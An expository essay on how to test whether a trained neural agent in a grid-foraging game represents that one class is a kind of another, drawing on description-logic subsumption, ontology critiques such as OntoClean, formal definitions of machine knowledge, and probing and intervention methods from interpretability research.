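# Testing Whether a Trained Agent Knows That One Thing Is a Kind of Another

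## The question and what a class hierarchy says

A class hierarchy orders kinds of things by generality. Apples, for example, fall under fruit, and fruit falls under food. Biologists, librarians and programmers draw up such hierarchies by hand, but a neural network learns from examples, usually without being given a hierarchy. Researchers therefore ask whether a trained network ends up with something like one anyway. They tend to put this in everyday words, asking whether the network "knows" that an apple is a kind of food. To answer, they need an exact definition of "a kind of" and a way to look for that relation in a network whose makers did not program it in.

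An agent is a trained neural network that receives observations and chooses actions. One such agent might play a small game on a grid of squares scattered with apples, pears, stones and logs. Each turn, it sees the squares around it and either moves to a neighbouring square or eats what is on its own. Moving uses energy. Eating an apple or a pear restores some, while eating a stone or a log restores none. The game ends when the agent runs out of energy. After a few million turns of practice, the agent heads towards apples and pears, avoids stones and logs, and goes for whichever fruit is nearer when it is short of energy.

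Two people watch the agent play for an afternoon. One concludes that it knows apples are food, because it eats them, hurries to them when its energy is low, and treats them exactly as it treats pears, the only other food in the game. The other objects that the agent has a habit about apples and a habit about pears that happen to look alike, and that nothing she saw required a notion of food that covers both. They agree on the facts and would make the same predictions about every further game on this grid. They disagree because "knows" can mean anything from the concepts of apple and food merely being present in the agent's state to the agent using one concept in dealing with the other.

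They might hope to settle it by looking inside the agent's neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the view of the grid as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces a score for every possible action. The lists in between are called activations, and they change from turn to turn with what the agent sees. During training, a program lets the agent play and slightly adjusts the weights so that choices that led to more energy become more likely. No one enters the word "apple" or "food" at any point.

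Researchers examine activations with two basic tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations. The researcher records the activations over, say, ten thousand turns, labels each turn by whether an apple lay straight ahead, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone, leaving the agent's network unchanged. If the probe then does well on new turns, the activations carry information about apples. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations during play. When a stone is ahead, the researcher might overwrite the agent's activations with those from a turn with an apple ahead and see whether the agent tries to eat the stone. Because a probe can reveal information that the agent never acts on, researchers use interventions to check whether the agent's choices depend on that information.

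Neither tool is useful without a statement to test. One can train a probe for apples and another for food, but one must also specify how the two should be related if apples are a kind of food.

### Subsumption

Logicians have an exact answer from the theory of ontologies. In computer science, an ontology is a formal list of the concepts and relations in a domain, with axioms that connect them. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) explains that the axioms are meant to exclude unintended interpretations of the vocabulary. Someone who reads only the words "apple" and "food" could take them to mean anything, and each axiom rules out some of those meanings.

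Engineers write many ontologies in description logic, a family of languages designed to be simple enough for a computer to reason in. Such an ontology has two parts. The TBox ("terminological box") holds general axioms about classes, and the ABox ("assertional box") holds facts about individuals. In Confalonieri and Guizzardi's university example, "every researcher is a person with a PhD title" goes into the TBox, and "Bob is a researcher" goes into the ABox. Six axioms make a usable TBox for the grid world.

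| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Apple ⊑ Fruit | Every apple is a fruit |
| Pear ⊑ Fruit | Every pear is a fruit |
| Fruit ⊑ Food | Every fruit is food |
| Food ⊑ ∃restores.Energy | Everything that is food restores some energy |
| Stone ⊔ Log ⊑ ¬Food | Nothing that is a stone or a log is food |
| Apple ⊑ ¬Pear | No apple is a pear |

The ABox changes from turn to turn. On one turn it might contain Apple(a₁), Stone(s₁) and nextTo(a₁, s₁), meaning that the individual a₁ is an apple, s₁ is a stone, and a₁ is next to s₁.

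Description logic expressions get their meaning from interpretations, which *A Parameterized Complexity View on Description Logic Reasoning* (2018) defines in the standard way. An interpretation I consists of a non-empty set of things, the domain, and a function that assigns each individual name a member of the domain, each class a subset of the domain, and each relation a set of pairs. It satisfies the axiom C ⊑ D when I(C) ⊆ I(D), that is, when the set for C lies inside the set for D. An interpretation that satisfies every axiom in the TBox is a model of the TBox. Under the definition in *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation*, D subsumes C relative to a TBox if and only if I(C) ⊆ I(D) for every model I of that TBox.

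The word "every" matters because two classes can have the same members in one level of the game and still be different classes. In a level with three apples, two pears, four stones and no logs, the set of foods and the set of fruits have the same five members, so each is a subset of the other. Food ⊑ Fruit still does not follow from the axioms, because all six remain true if we add a loaf of bread that is a food, restores energy and is not a fruit. The set of logs in this level is empty, which makes it a subset of the set of apples, but a log is not a kind of apple. *Classes*, a textbook treatment in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of green unicorns and chairs exactly 124 metres high. Both classes are empty, but they are different because a chair of that height would not be a unicorn. The textbook therefore takes a class to contain potential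 members as well as actual ones. An agent that has only played on this grid has never encountered a loaf, so fruit and food coincide in its experience.

The definition has two consequences that later tests use, transitivity and inheritance. In any model of the TBox, every apple is a fruit by the axiom Apple ⊑ Fruit, and every fruit is a food by Fruit ⊑ Food. Every apple is therefore a food, so Apple ⊑ Food holds by transitivity, although it is not a stated axiom. Inheritance follows by the same reasoning. Everything that is food restores energy, and every apple is food, so every apple restores energy, including a₁. Properties are inherited only downwards. If someone adds that apples are round, nothing follows about fruit in general or about pears.

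An equivalent definition of subsumption is that no counterexample exists. Apple ⊑ Food holds when no model contains an apple that is not food. Many reasoning programs try to construct a model with such an apple, and report that the subsumption holds when every attempt leads to a contradiction. Saying that all apples are food is also equivalent to saying that whatever is not food is not an apple, so the axiom about stones already implies that no stone is an apple.

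People use general classes because subclasses and members inherit their properties. In the textbook's example, every Lemon computer has a lemon logo, the "Lemon laptop 10000" is a subclass of Lemon computers, and computer 2347 is one of those laptops. The knowledge base stores the fact about the logo once, for all Lemon computers, and a rule derives it for computer 2347 and every laptop added later. The textbook calls a class a "natural kind" only if it shortens the total description in this way, as "mammal" does. In the grid world, "food" shortens the description very little, because one axiom about food replaces one about apples and one about pears. The saving would be large with fifty edible things, but the sceptic has a point that an agent with two foods can get by on two habits.

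### What "is a" has meant

Before description logic, researchers often represented knowledge as a semantic network, which *Semantic Networks* (Sowa, 1987) describes as a graph of nodes joined by arcs. The most common arc was labeled "is-a". Its meaning looked obvious, but different systems gave it different meanings. In *What is-a is and isn't* (1983), Ronald Brachman catalogued these meanings, found differences between systems that looked alike, and proposed breaking the link into its semantic components and using those as the building blocks instead.

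*Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) lists six of the meanings that Brachman found for the link between one general concept and another. In "an apple is a food", the link may relate a subset to its superset, the set of apples to the set of foods. It may relate a special predicate to a general one: if something is an apple, it is food. It may mark apple as a recognised kind of food, which "apple that lies next to a stone" is not, even though every such apple is food. It may express conceptual containment, as when being a polygon is part of what "triangle" means; a person who did not realise that apples are food would then not have grasped the word "apple". It may restrict what can fill a slot, so that the thing eaten in an eating event has to be food. Or it may relate a set to its prototype, the typical food that comes to mind. Subsumption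 captures the first two meanings, provided that they are required to hold in all models, but leaves out what the others add.

Brachman's list does not include some relations that do not hold between classes in this sense, but that people express with the same verb or mistake for the same link. Ontogenesis (2010), a site where biomedical ontologists explain their work, warns of three: instance-of, member-of and part-of.

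Instance-of joins an individual to a class. English uses "is" for both Apple(a₁) and Apple ⊑ Food, but they obey different rules. The textbook uses separate properties for them, "type" and "subClassOf", and connects them with the rule that if X has type S and S is a subclass of C, then X has type C. Instance-of links cannot be chained. The apple a₁ is an instance of Apple, and Apple is an instance of "classes with five letters in their name", but a₁ is not a class with five letters in its name. The difference matters for an agent because a network can pick out one particular apple, such as the one by the north wall, without grouping it with any other.

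A part doesn't necessarily share the properties of the whole. A pip is part of an apple but is not an apple, so knowing that apples restore energy doesn't tell us whether pips do. Being made of something is a similar relation, but it is easier to mistake for being a kind of something because people often use "is" for both. In *An Overview of OntoClean*, which describes their method for checking taxonomies, Guarino and Welty conclude that oceans are composed of water and are not a kind of water, although the sentence "all oceans are water" seems to make them a subclass. They reason that an amount of water remains the same amount however it is scattered, whereas an ocean is a single bounded thing.

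Similarity needs particular care with neural networks because it is the easiest thing to measure in them. A researcher can quickly calculate the distance between the agent's activations for apples and its activations for pears. But similarity is symmetric, so apples are as similar to pears as pears are to apples. Subsumption between distinct classes runs only one way, since two classes that subsumed each other would have the same members in every model. The distance between two concepts' activations, however small, therefore cannot show which concept is more general, or that either is.

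Overlap in the data is the remaining thing that can be mistaken for a kind-of relation. If every apple in the training levels happened to be red, "apple" and "red thing" would go together there without exception, but only by accident. Overlap can also be large but incomplete. Burgun and Bodenreider found an example in the US National Library of Medicine's Metathesaurus, which merges dozens of medical vocabularies. It listed Addison's disease as a kind of autoimmune disease, which is true of many cases but not all. Tuberculosis can also cause Addison's disease, and "tuberculous Addison's disease" is listed under the general entry. Following the links upwards therefore leads to the false conclusion that a disease caused by tuberculosis is autoimmune. The link to autoimmune disease meant only "is generally a", and that relation is not transitive, because its exceptions can include every member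 of a lower class.

They report a related error in the same collection. It listed "hip dislocation" as a synonym of "acquired hip dislocation", because most dislocated hips come from injuries, and so "congenital hip dislocation" became a child of the acquired kind. The editors had treated the typical case as the whole class. A network that learns from examples could make the same mistake, since most of its examples are typical cases.

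### Exceptions

Programmers also speak of classes and subclasses, and their hierarchies share a history with those of knowledge representation, but the two treat exceptions differently. In an object-oriented language such as Python, a programmer can define a class Bird with a method for flying, make Penguin a subclass of Bird, and override the method in Penguin so that penguins don't fly. The program runs without error. The equivalent axioms are Bird ⊑ Flier, Penguin ⊑ Bird, and Penguin ⊑ ¬Flier. The first two imply that every penguin flies, and the third that none does. Because the axioms allow no exceptions, all three can hold only in a model with no penguins, and adding a penguin to the ABox makes the ontology inconsistent.

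Overriding a method in Python does not change an object's class membership, so a Penguin object that cannot fly still counts as a Bird wherever the program requires one. Similarly, a person who says that penguins are birds that cannot fly keeps the class link but gives up one of the properties that usually come with it.

Several older knowledge-representation systems followed programmers in treating every property of a class as a default that a subclass could cancel. In *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, Brachman (1985) objected that cancellation makes it easy to describe a three-legged elephant but impossible to form composite descriptions, whose meaning depends on their parts and how these fit together. If being an apple and being next to a stone are both mere defaults, something can fit the description "apple next to a stone" without being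 an apple or being next to a stone. A hierarchy made up only of defaults therefore supports expectations about a thing but no certain conclusions.

The choice between the strict reading and the reading with defaults affects how to judge what an agent has learned. Suppose the game's designer adds rotten apples, which restore no energy. Under the strict reading, Apple ⊑ Food is now false, and we can say only that fresh apples are food. Under the reading with defaults, apples are still food and rotten ones are an exception. Now suppose the agent learns to eat fresh apples and leave rotten ones. Under the strict reading, it would be wrong to treat "apple" as lying wholly inside "food", but with defaults it would be right to do so, as long as it also corrected for rot. Testers have to choose a reading before they look at the results, because otherwise nearly any result will pass.

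The comparison with programming can mislead in other ways too. According to the textbook, an object in Java belongs to a single lowest-level class, while a real person may be a football coach, a mathematician and a mother. A program also cannot be uncertain about its own data structures, but anyone who deals with the world can be uncertain about what kind of thing is in front of them. The grid game is itself a program, and its source code quite possibly makes Apple a subclass of Food, but that doesn't help the agent, which sees coloured squares, sometimes from a distance. Its activations may well represent that something is probably an apple.

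### WordNet and Wikidata

Researchers who test real networks rarely write their own axioms. They usually use a large hierarchy that others have built, and two are used more than any others.

WordNet is a lexical database of English that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton began in the 1980s. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense, so the fruit "apple" and the tree "apple" have separate entries. Version 3.0 has about 117,000 synsets, some 82,000 of them for nouns. The main link between noun synsets connects a word to its hypernym, a word for a more general class. One path of hypernyms from the fruit goes through "edible fruit", "produce", "food" and "solid" to "matter". WordNet is well known in machine learning partly because of ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many image classifiers. ImageNet's categories are WordNet noun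 synsets, so every label has a position in the hierarchy.

Wikidata is a free, volunteer-edited database that began in 2012 as a companion to Wikipedia and has more than a hundred million items. It covers named individuals (people, towns, films) far more fully than WordNet does, and it has separate properties for "instance of", "subclass of" and "part of". But contributors disagree about which property fits, and some items are linked to the same class by both "instance of" and "subclass of".

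Neither resource is a TBox in the full sense. WordNet has nothing that corresponds to the axiom about stones and logs. It has no path from "stone" to "food", but a missing path may mean either that stones are not food or that nobody added the link. A researcher who needs negative examples has to assume the former. The existing links also vary in meaning, as Brachman would have predicted, and the variation adds up over several steps. In WordNet 1.6, Burgun and Bodenreider followed the hypernyms of "fever" through "symptom", "evidence", "information" and "cognition" to "psychological feature". Each step has some justification, since a fever is a symptom and a symptom is evidence to a doctor, but the whole chain classifies a raised temperature as something mental. A network that correctly separated fevers from thoughts would be marked wrong against this standard. Scores against WordNet are therefore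 more trustworthy over one or two steps among concrete things than over long chains to abstract categories.

### Whether "food" can stand above "apple"

The example question is itself difficult because some ontologists hold that an apple is not a kind of food, even though they accept that apples are edible.

The argument comes from OntoClean, a method that Guarino and Welty developed around 2000 to find faults in taxonomies. The method classifies properties by whether the things that have them could lack them. A property is rigid if it is essential to everything that has it. "Human" is rigid because a human being cannot stop being human and still exist. A property is anti-rigid if it is essential to none of the things that have it. "Student" is anti-rigid because every student could stop being a student. It follows that an anti-rigid property cannot subsume a rigid one. If all humans were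 necessarily students, no human could stop being a student, because no human can stop being human, and "student" would not be anti-rigid.

Guarino and Welty apply the rule to a sample taxonomy that places apples under food and takes most of its links from existing resources, including WordNet. They count "apple" as rigid and treat "food" as a role, a part that a thing plays in an event of eating (description logicians also use "role" for any relation between two things). On this view nothing is essentially food, since even a stuffed turkey on a holiday table may never be eaten and so may not end up as food. "Food" is therefore anti-rigid and cannot subsume "apple", so the link must be removed. They suggest that the link actually recorded a purpose, namely that apples are for eating. The link also breaks another of their rules, which prevents a property of amounts of matter from subsuming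 a property of wholes with boundaries. They take a quantity of food to be an amount of matter, which can be divided and scattered, and an apple to be a whole. WordNet's path from "apple" through "food" to "matter" violates this second rule.

In *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* (2001), Kaplan showed that the rule about rigidity did not follow from the definitions in Guarino and Welty's early papers. Under those definitions, one property subsumed another if everything with the second property in fact had the first. Kaplan's counterexample used two possible worlds and a single object. In the terms of the game, the object is an apple in both worlds, but it is food only in the actual one, because in the other the designer has changed the rules so that apples restore nothing. "Apple" is then rigid and "food" anti-rigid, yet food subsumes apple because every apple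 in the actual world is food. Kaplan had no objection to the intuition behind the rule, and showed that the rule holds if subsumption has to obtain in all possible worlds. Guarino and Welty's later overview uses that stronger definition, with the words "for every possible state of affairs".

The dispute is thus partly about which apples "every apple" covers. If it covers only the apples in the current game, all parties can agree that apples are food. If it covers apples in every possible situation, the answer depends on what "food" means, and Guarino and Welty claim no authority on that question. They present their labels as first decisions, open to revision, and their method as a way to find out what follows from them. Description logic on its own does not raise the issue, because it has no notion of rigidity and permits the axiom Fruit ⊑ Food.

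A researcher who trains a probe has to decide what counts as food, because the probe needs labels. Suppose that the agent has just eaten, its energy is full, and it walks past an apple without stopping. If food is whatever plays a part in a meal, the label for "food in view" is no, but it is yes a hundred turns later, when the agent comes back hungry and eats the same apple. If food is whatever can nourish, the label is yes both times. The two sets of labels will train two different probes on the same activations, and one may succeed where the other fails. In the grid world, the designer can define food as anything that restores energy to an agent that eats it. Every apple is then food in every state that the rules of the game allow, whether or not any agent ever eats it, and Apple ⊑ Food holds as long as those rules stay the same.

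## What it means for an agent to know that one thing is a kind of another

In 2021 a challenge circulated among AI safety researchers to take the best go-playing program in the world and come to know everything it knows about go. Someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an opponent who copied its moves, without playing the game out. They could also write a new program that played the same way, without copying the original's parameters. Readers raised practical doubts. For instance, the program might choose its moves using a weighted sum of twenty thousand board features, with weights that no one could summarise. A more basic objection was that nobody had defined "know". On some meanings, the task is hopeless, like writing down an athlete's instincts as a list of statements.

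The critic who pressed this point also proposed that to know X is to have a mental model that corresponds fairly well to reality and from which one can fairly easily extract X. The two sides soon disagreed about whether the program that trains a go network knows the rules of go. The program has to work out who won each practice game, so its code contains the rules, and anyone can read them there. The critic thought it didn't know them, because the code was too simple to count as a mental model. He added that a sorting program sorts lists, and that saying it knows how to sort them tells us nothing more.

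The definition leaves open what counts as a model and how much effort "fairly easily" allows. The amount of effort matters a good deal in the apple example because, with enough labelled examples and a powerful enough classifier, a researcher can extract almost anything from an agent's activations, including distinctions that the classifier learned during its own training.

### What a machine's state guarantees

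Robot designers had needed a definition of machine knowledge decades earlier, and Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, compared two definitions. Under the standard definition at the time, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence expressing the fact, or sentences that imply it. A computer that stores the grid world's TBox would know that apples are food, because the axioms about apples and fruit imply it. The foraging agent stores no sentences, so by this definition it knows nothing, not even that there is an apple in front of it.

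Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, relates the state of the machine to the state of its surroundings. Kaelbling and Rosenschein define this relation in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990). Let x be a variable inside the machine and s the present state of the world. Then x carries the information that p in s, written K(x, p), if p is true in every world state in which x has the same value as in s.

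For the foraging agent, x could be the activations of one layer. Suppose an apple lies ahead and the layer has certain values. If an apple lies ahead in every situation the game allows where the layer has exactly those values, the layer carries the information that an apple lies ahead. If the object is a distant pear in some of those situations, the layer carries only the information that an apple or a pear lies ahead.

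Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, use the same idea for systems with several components. A global state lists the state of the environment and the local state of each component, and a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state in which that component's local state is the same. They call this notion of knowledge external. Designers use it to reason about a machine, and the machine cannot answer questions on the strength of it. It obeys the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge. Whatever a component knows is true, and the component also knows what it knows and what it does not know. It knows all the logical consequences of its knowledge as well, which Kaelbling and Rosenschein write as

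K(x, p → q) → (K(x, p) → K(x, q)).

If x carries the information that p implies q, and carries the information that p, then it carries the information that q.

Human beings do not satisfy the axiom that an agent knows all the consequences of what it knows, but a very simple machine can. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, point out that the machine need not store any formulas. A 1994 web page on their approach, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example from Kaelbling. A designer tells a compiler that whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining, and that whenever it is raining, the ground is wet. She asks for a circuit with an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. The simplest circuit the compiler can produce is a wire from bit 1 to the output. The compiler was given the general fact that rain makes the ground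 wet, but nobody could discover that fact by inspecting the wire.

A signal that is on only when an apple lies ahead also carries the information that food lies ahead, because every apple is food. The designer can therefore describe it as a signal for apples or as a signal for food. But the agent has done nothing to connect apples with food, and it may have no signal that responds to food in general.

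### Information and action

The situated-automata definition is all or nothing, since one exception among millions of situations is enough to destroy a piece of knowledge. A natural way to soften it is to measure how much the agent's state tells us about the world. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H, the entropy, is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. If an apple lies ahead on one turn in four, the uncertainty about whether there is one comes to about 0.81 bits. Activations that always settle the question share 0.81 bits with it. Activations that have nothing to do with apples share none, and unreliable ones fall in between.

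By this measure, ordinary objects count as knowing a surprising amount. When light from a real apple on a table enters a robot's camera, some of the light also strikes a nearby stone and disturbs a few of its electrons. Someone with fine enough instruments could in principle work out from the stone where the apple was. The stone therefore has mutual information with the apple's position, and so does the robot's casing.

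Counting only differences that a computer itself responds to, such as the zeros and ones in its memory, would exclude the stone, but a recording device would still score too high. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course slightly and carries on, while saving all its sensor data to a hard drive. This kart shares more information with the track than one that uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn. Calculating a map from its recordings would not raise the first kart's score, because the calculation would add no new information about the track.

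Flint therefore considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. If a right turn were replaced with a left one just as the camera-driven kart entered it, the kart would handle the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally, because it would already have partly committed to going right. The kart that bumps into walls would do equally well either way, with or without the hard drive. Flint's general test is to leave an agent in one environment for a while, move it suddenly to another, and compare its performance with what it would have been had it started there. The more the move systematically hurts its performance, the more the agent had learned about the first environment.

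Flint's own counterexample is a ship that sinks with an accurate chart of a coastline that its crew have just drawn. No one ever acted on the chart, so by this test there was no knowledge, though anyone aboard could have seen that the crew were making a good map. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment on Flint's post that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect people to read maps. Similarly, a network's activations may contain an accurate map that no later layer uses.

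Another definition also starts from action but considers everything the agent could do. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every environment, and P is the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact divides the environments into groups, for example those with an apple ahead and those without. The agent knows the fact if it can make its policy depend on it. More exactly, it knows the fact if P also contains every policy made by choosing a policy from P for each group and following it in that group. If the foraging agent could always eat, and could always turn left, then knowing whether an apple lies ahead means it could also eat when there is one and turn left when there isn't.

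This definition usefully credits an agent with knowledge that it happens not to use. But it relies on "could", which is hard to define for a network whose weights are fixed. It also has the odd implication that anything with only one possible policy knows every fact. A stone, for example, can only lie still, and combining that policy with itself yields the same policy.

### A fact that never varies

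The stone that knows everything could be put down to a careless definition. With "every apple is food", however, the trouble goes deeper, and it arises however carefully we choose the system. Under the situated-automata definition, it takes four steps:

1. A system knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the system is in the same state.
2. The possible situations are those that the rules of the game allow.
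3. In all of those situations, every apple is food.
4. So for any system in any state, "every apple is food" is true in every possible situation in which the system is in that state, and the system knows it.

This result does not depend on training. A network with random weights, an agent that starved because it kept trying to eat logs, and the stones in the game all count as knowing that apples are food.

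Mutual information gives the opposite result. Let Y be the answer to "Is every apple food?" In this game the answer is always yes, so its entropy H(Y) is 0. The mutual information between two variables can never exceed the entropy of either, so every system has zero mutual information with the fact that apples are food, including the designer who wrote the rule. The definition by policies gives the first result again. Because the fact never varies, all environments fall into one group, and "combining" policies just means choosing one that the agent could already carry out.

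Both verdicts are mathematically correct. The definitions suit facts that change, such as whether it is raining or where the satellite is, and a designer who wants to know what a sensor reveals has little reason to ask about other facts. But the definitions cannot distinguish the trained agent from a stone on subclass facts.

Probes have the same problem. To train a probe for "every apple is food", the researcher would need some turns on which that was false. She has none, so a classifier that always answered yes would be right every time.

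The trained agent does differ from the stone in other ways. Some parts of its activations respond to apples and others to food, and these parts may be connected. A useful test of whether it knows that apples are food must therefore examine how its concepts of apple and food are related.

One might reply that we made the fact invariable by considering only situations that obey the rules. Suppose we add a barren version of the game, in which apples look the same but restore no energy. The stones then no longer know that apples are food, because a stone can be in the same state in either version. But the trained agent doesn't know it either, at least if we consider only its activations. Until it eats something in the barren version, it may see exactly what it would see in the ordinary one, so its activations are compatible with both.

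The reply is stronger if we count the weights as part of the agent's state. We could train fifty agents on the ordinary game and fifty on the barren one. If each agent's weights reveal which game it learned on, they carry a full bit of information about whether apples are food, while a stone carries none. Flint's relocation test also detects a difference, because an agent trained on the ordinary game would waste turns on apples in the barren one and do worse than an agent trained there.

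This is an improvement, but it detects only that the agent learned to get energy from apples. An agent with one habit for apples and another for pears would pass as easily as one with a general notion of food. An agent would pass even in a game where apples were the only thing to eat, though it would have no reason to form a more general class. The reply also cannot be used for Apple ⊑ Fruit. The designer can easily write a game in which apples do not nourish, but if she writes one in which apples are not fruit, she has probably changed the meaning of one of the words.

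There is also no neutral rule for choosing which situations to add. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that the information a signal carries depends on the constraints on the rest of the system. The more a designer assumes about the rest, the more she can deduce from the signal. Fagin and colleagues found that whether a component can reach certain states of knowledge depends on such assumptions, for instance on whether components ever forget. Someone who wants to conclude that the foraging agent knows apples are food, or that it doesn't, can usually find a set of situations that gives that answer.

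### Concepts and propositions

Philosophers have also asked what makes an internal state be about one thing and not another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers who study the insides of networks should look for more than concepts, because the same concepts can be active in very different thoughts. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. In his view, researchers need to identify the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, for example whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or supposes it for the sake of argument.

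If the activations for "apple" and "food" tend to appear together, the agent might be representing that apples are food, that this apple is near some food, or that apples are not food. It is hard to see how representing that apples are not food would help an agent on the grid, but a language model often processes sentences denying that one thing is a kind of another.

Chalmers mentions two views of what a proposition is, and only the second helps here. On the first, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Every apple is food", "every pear is food" and "every stone is a stone" are then the same proposition within the game, since all three are true in every world it allows. This brings back the problem of the invariable fact. On the second view, a proposition is a structure composed of concepts, so "every apple is food" contains a concept of apple and "every pear is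 food" does not. We can then ask whether the agent has the concepts and whether they are joined in the right way.

A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers calls such standing beliefs dispositional and places them in a network's weights, while he places active judgments in its activations. For the foraging agent, "an apple lies ahead" would be an active judgment, but "apples are food" would normally be a standing belief, so a researcher who watches the activations for a moment when the agent "thinks" it may well never find one. She has to infer the belief from how the activations for apple and food behave together over many turns.

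According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content rely on two principles, information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents apples if it correlates with apples under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Under the use principle, a state represents apples if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at apples. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly combine the two. Probes correspond to the information principle and interventions to the use principle. Chalmers discusses an example in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found with probes that its activations encoded which tiles were on which squares. When researchers changed the activations from "black tile on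 e4" to "white tile on e4", the network made moves that suited the altered board.

The probes could be trained because the Othello board changes from move to move. To study a fact that stays the same, researchers can alter the network instead. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues traced "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to particular layers of a language model and adjusted the weights there until the model's output placed the tower in Rome. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. But the change worked in only one direction. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this fragility as a sign that the method had not uncovered a robust representation of the fact. It may have found something closer to a habit of completing one phrase with another, which is what the sceptic suspects of the agent and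 its apples.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds a third condition, that a representation must be able to be wrong. Chalmers regards this more as a requirement on theories of content than as a principle that determines what a state represents. Either way, the situated-automata definition does not meet this condition. If a layer sometimes takes on its "apple" values when the agent faces a round red stone, then by that definition the layer never carried the information that an apple was ahead, only that an apple or such a stone was. We would rather say that the agent mistook the stone for an apple.

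Mistakes are useful evidence of whether an agent itself links apples to food. When the agent classifies everything correctly, its activations for apple and food occur together because apples are food, even if two unconnected parts of the network detect them. If the agent mistakes a round red stone for an apple and also registers food, the link is more likely to be in the agent, because the stone is not food. This evidence is not conclusive, since a separate food detector might also respond to round red things, so a tester would want several kinds of mistake.

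One can object that Chalmers asks too much of simple agents, since belief and desire come from everyday psychology and philosophers dispute whether machines have either. He replies by using the terms more loosely. A thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and aims at another one, whether or not it has a mind, and a bee's or a mouse's map-like sense of place can be true or false without resembling a sentence. In this looser sense, the foraging agent can certainly represent that an apple lies ahead, but it is less clear that it could represent a generalisation about all apples. The relations between its concepts can still serve many of the purposes that such a generalisation serves for us, and researchers can test those relations one at a time.

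### Four readings

"The agent knows that apples are food" can mean at least four things about its concepts. The working classification below is not used by any of the writers above. Here, the agent's state registers an apple when its activations show the pattern that a tester has identified with "apple ahead", whether or not an apple is there. The same definition applies to food.

**Presence** means that the state distinguishes apples from everything else, and food from everything else. On new turns, the tester can tell from the activations whether there is an apple ahead and whether there is food ahead.

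**Inclusion** means that whenever the agent's state registers an apple, even mistakenly, it also registers food, but it sometimes registers food without registering an apple. If the state registers things to a degree, it should register food at least as strongly as apple. For example, an agent that is 70 per cent confident that a distant object is an apple should be at least 70 per cent confident that it is food.

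**Inheritance** means that the agent applies to apples what it learns about food in general. Suppose the designer makes eating at full energy harmful, and the agent learns this in levels that contain many foods but no apples. When it encounters apples again, it should avoid eating them at full energy.

**Use.** Changing whether the agent's internal state registers food changes how the agent treats an apple. If the tester removes the food pattern from the activations but leaves the apple pattern in place, the agent should lose interest in the apple.

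Presence is the weakest of the four, but an agent can still fail it, unexpectedly, by losing the specific class while keeping the general one. Apples and pears restore the same energy, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the difference between them. Suppose an agent's middle layers turn both into the same activations, so it treats them identically. Kaelbling and Rosenschein explain that when a function gives the same output for two inputs, one of which goes with p and the other with q, the output carries only the information that p or q. They call this a form of forgetting. After those layers, the agent's state carries only the information "apple or pear", which on this grid is exactly food.

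A careless tester could miss this by looking only at a probe's overall accuracy. Suppose that out of ten thousand turns, an apple lies ahead on a thousand, a pear on another thousand, and neither on the rest. A probe that answers "apple" whenever the state registers food will be wrong about every pear but right on every other turn, so it scores 90 per cent. A probe that always answers "no apple" gets the same score. The tester therefore has to check whether the probe can tell apples from pears. She also has to choose the layer with care, because apple and pear squares have different colours, and the earliest layers may well preserve a distinction that later ones drop.

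This agent cannot recognize apples as apples, so it has no concept of apple to place under food. For the same reason, it also seems to do well on the stronger readings. If it learns something about pears, it will immediately apply the lesson to apples, and removing the food pattern will make it walk past apples. Inheritance and use are therefore evidence of a class link only in an agent that has both concepts.

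The sceptic who watched the foraging agent had a different agent in mind, one with a separate habit for each fruit. Its activations contain an apple signal and a pear signal, each of which leads separately to eating, but no part of the network represents food. A probe for food will still succeed, because it can add the two signals together. It will also detect food whenever the apple signal is on, even by mistake, so the agent seems to pass the test for inclusion as well as the test for presence. But the tester supplied the class herself, and with enough freedom to combine signals she could find almost any class. What this agent learns about pears need not affect how it treats apples, and it has no food signal whose removal would change its behaviour.

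A third agent has the same two signals, but both go through a shared food signal that makes the agent eat. This agent would satisfy the spectator who said that the agent knew apples were food.

| Agent | Presence | Inclusion | Inheritance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell apples from pears | Food only | No, for lack of an apple concept | In appearance only | In appearance only |
| Separate habits for apples and pears | Yes, if the probe may add signals | Yes, if the probe may add signals | Not to be expected | No |
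| Apple and pear signals feed a shared food signal | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it learns | Yes |

All three agents could behave identically on the original grid, which is why an afternoon's watching did not settle the argument.

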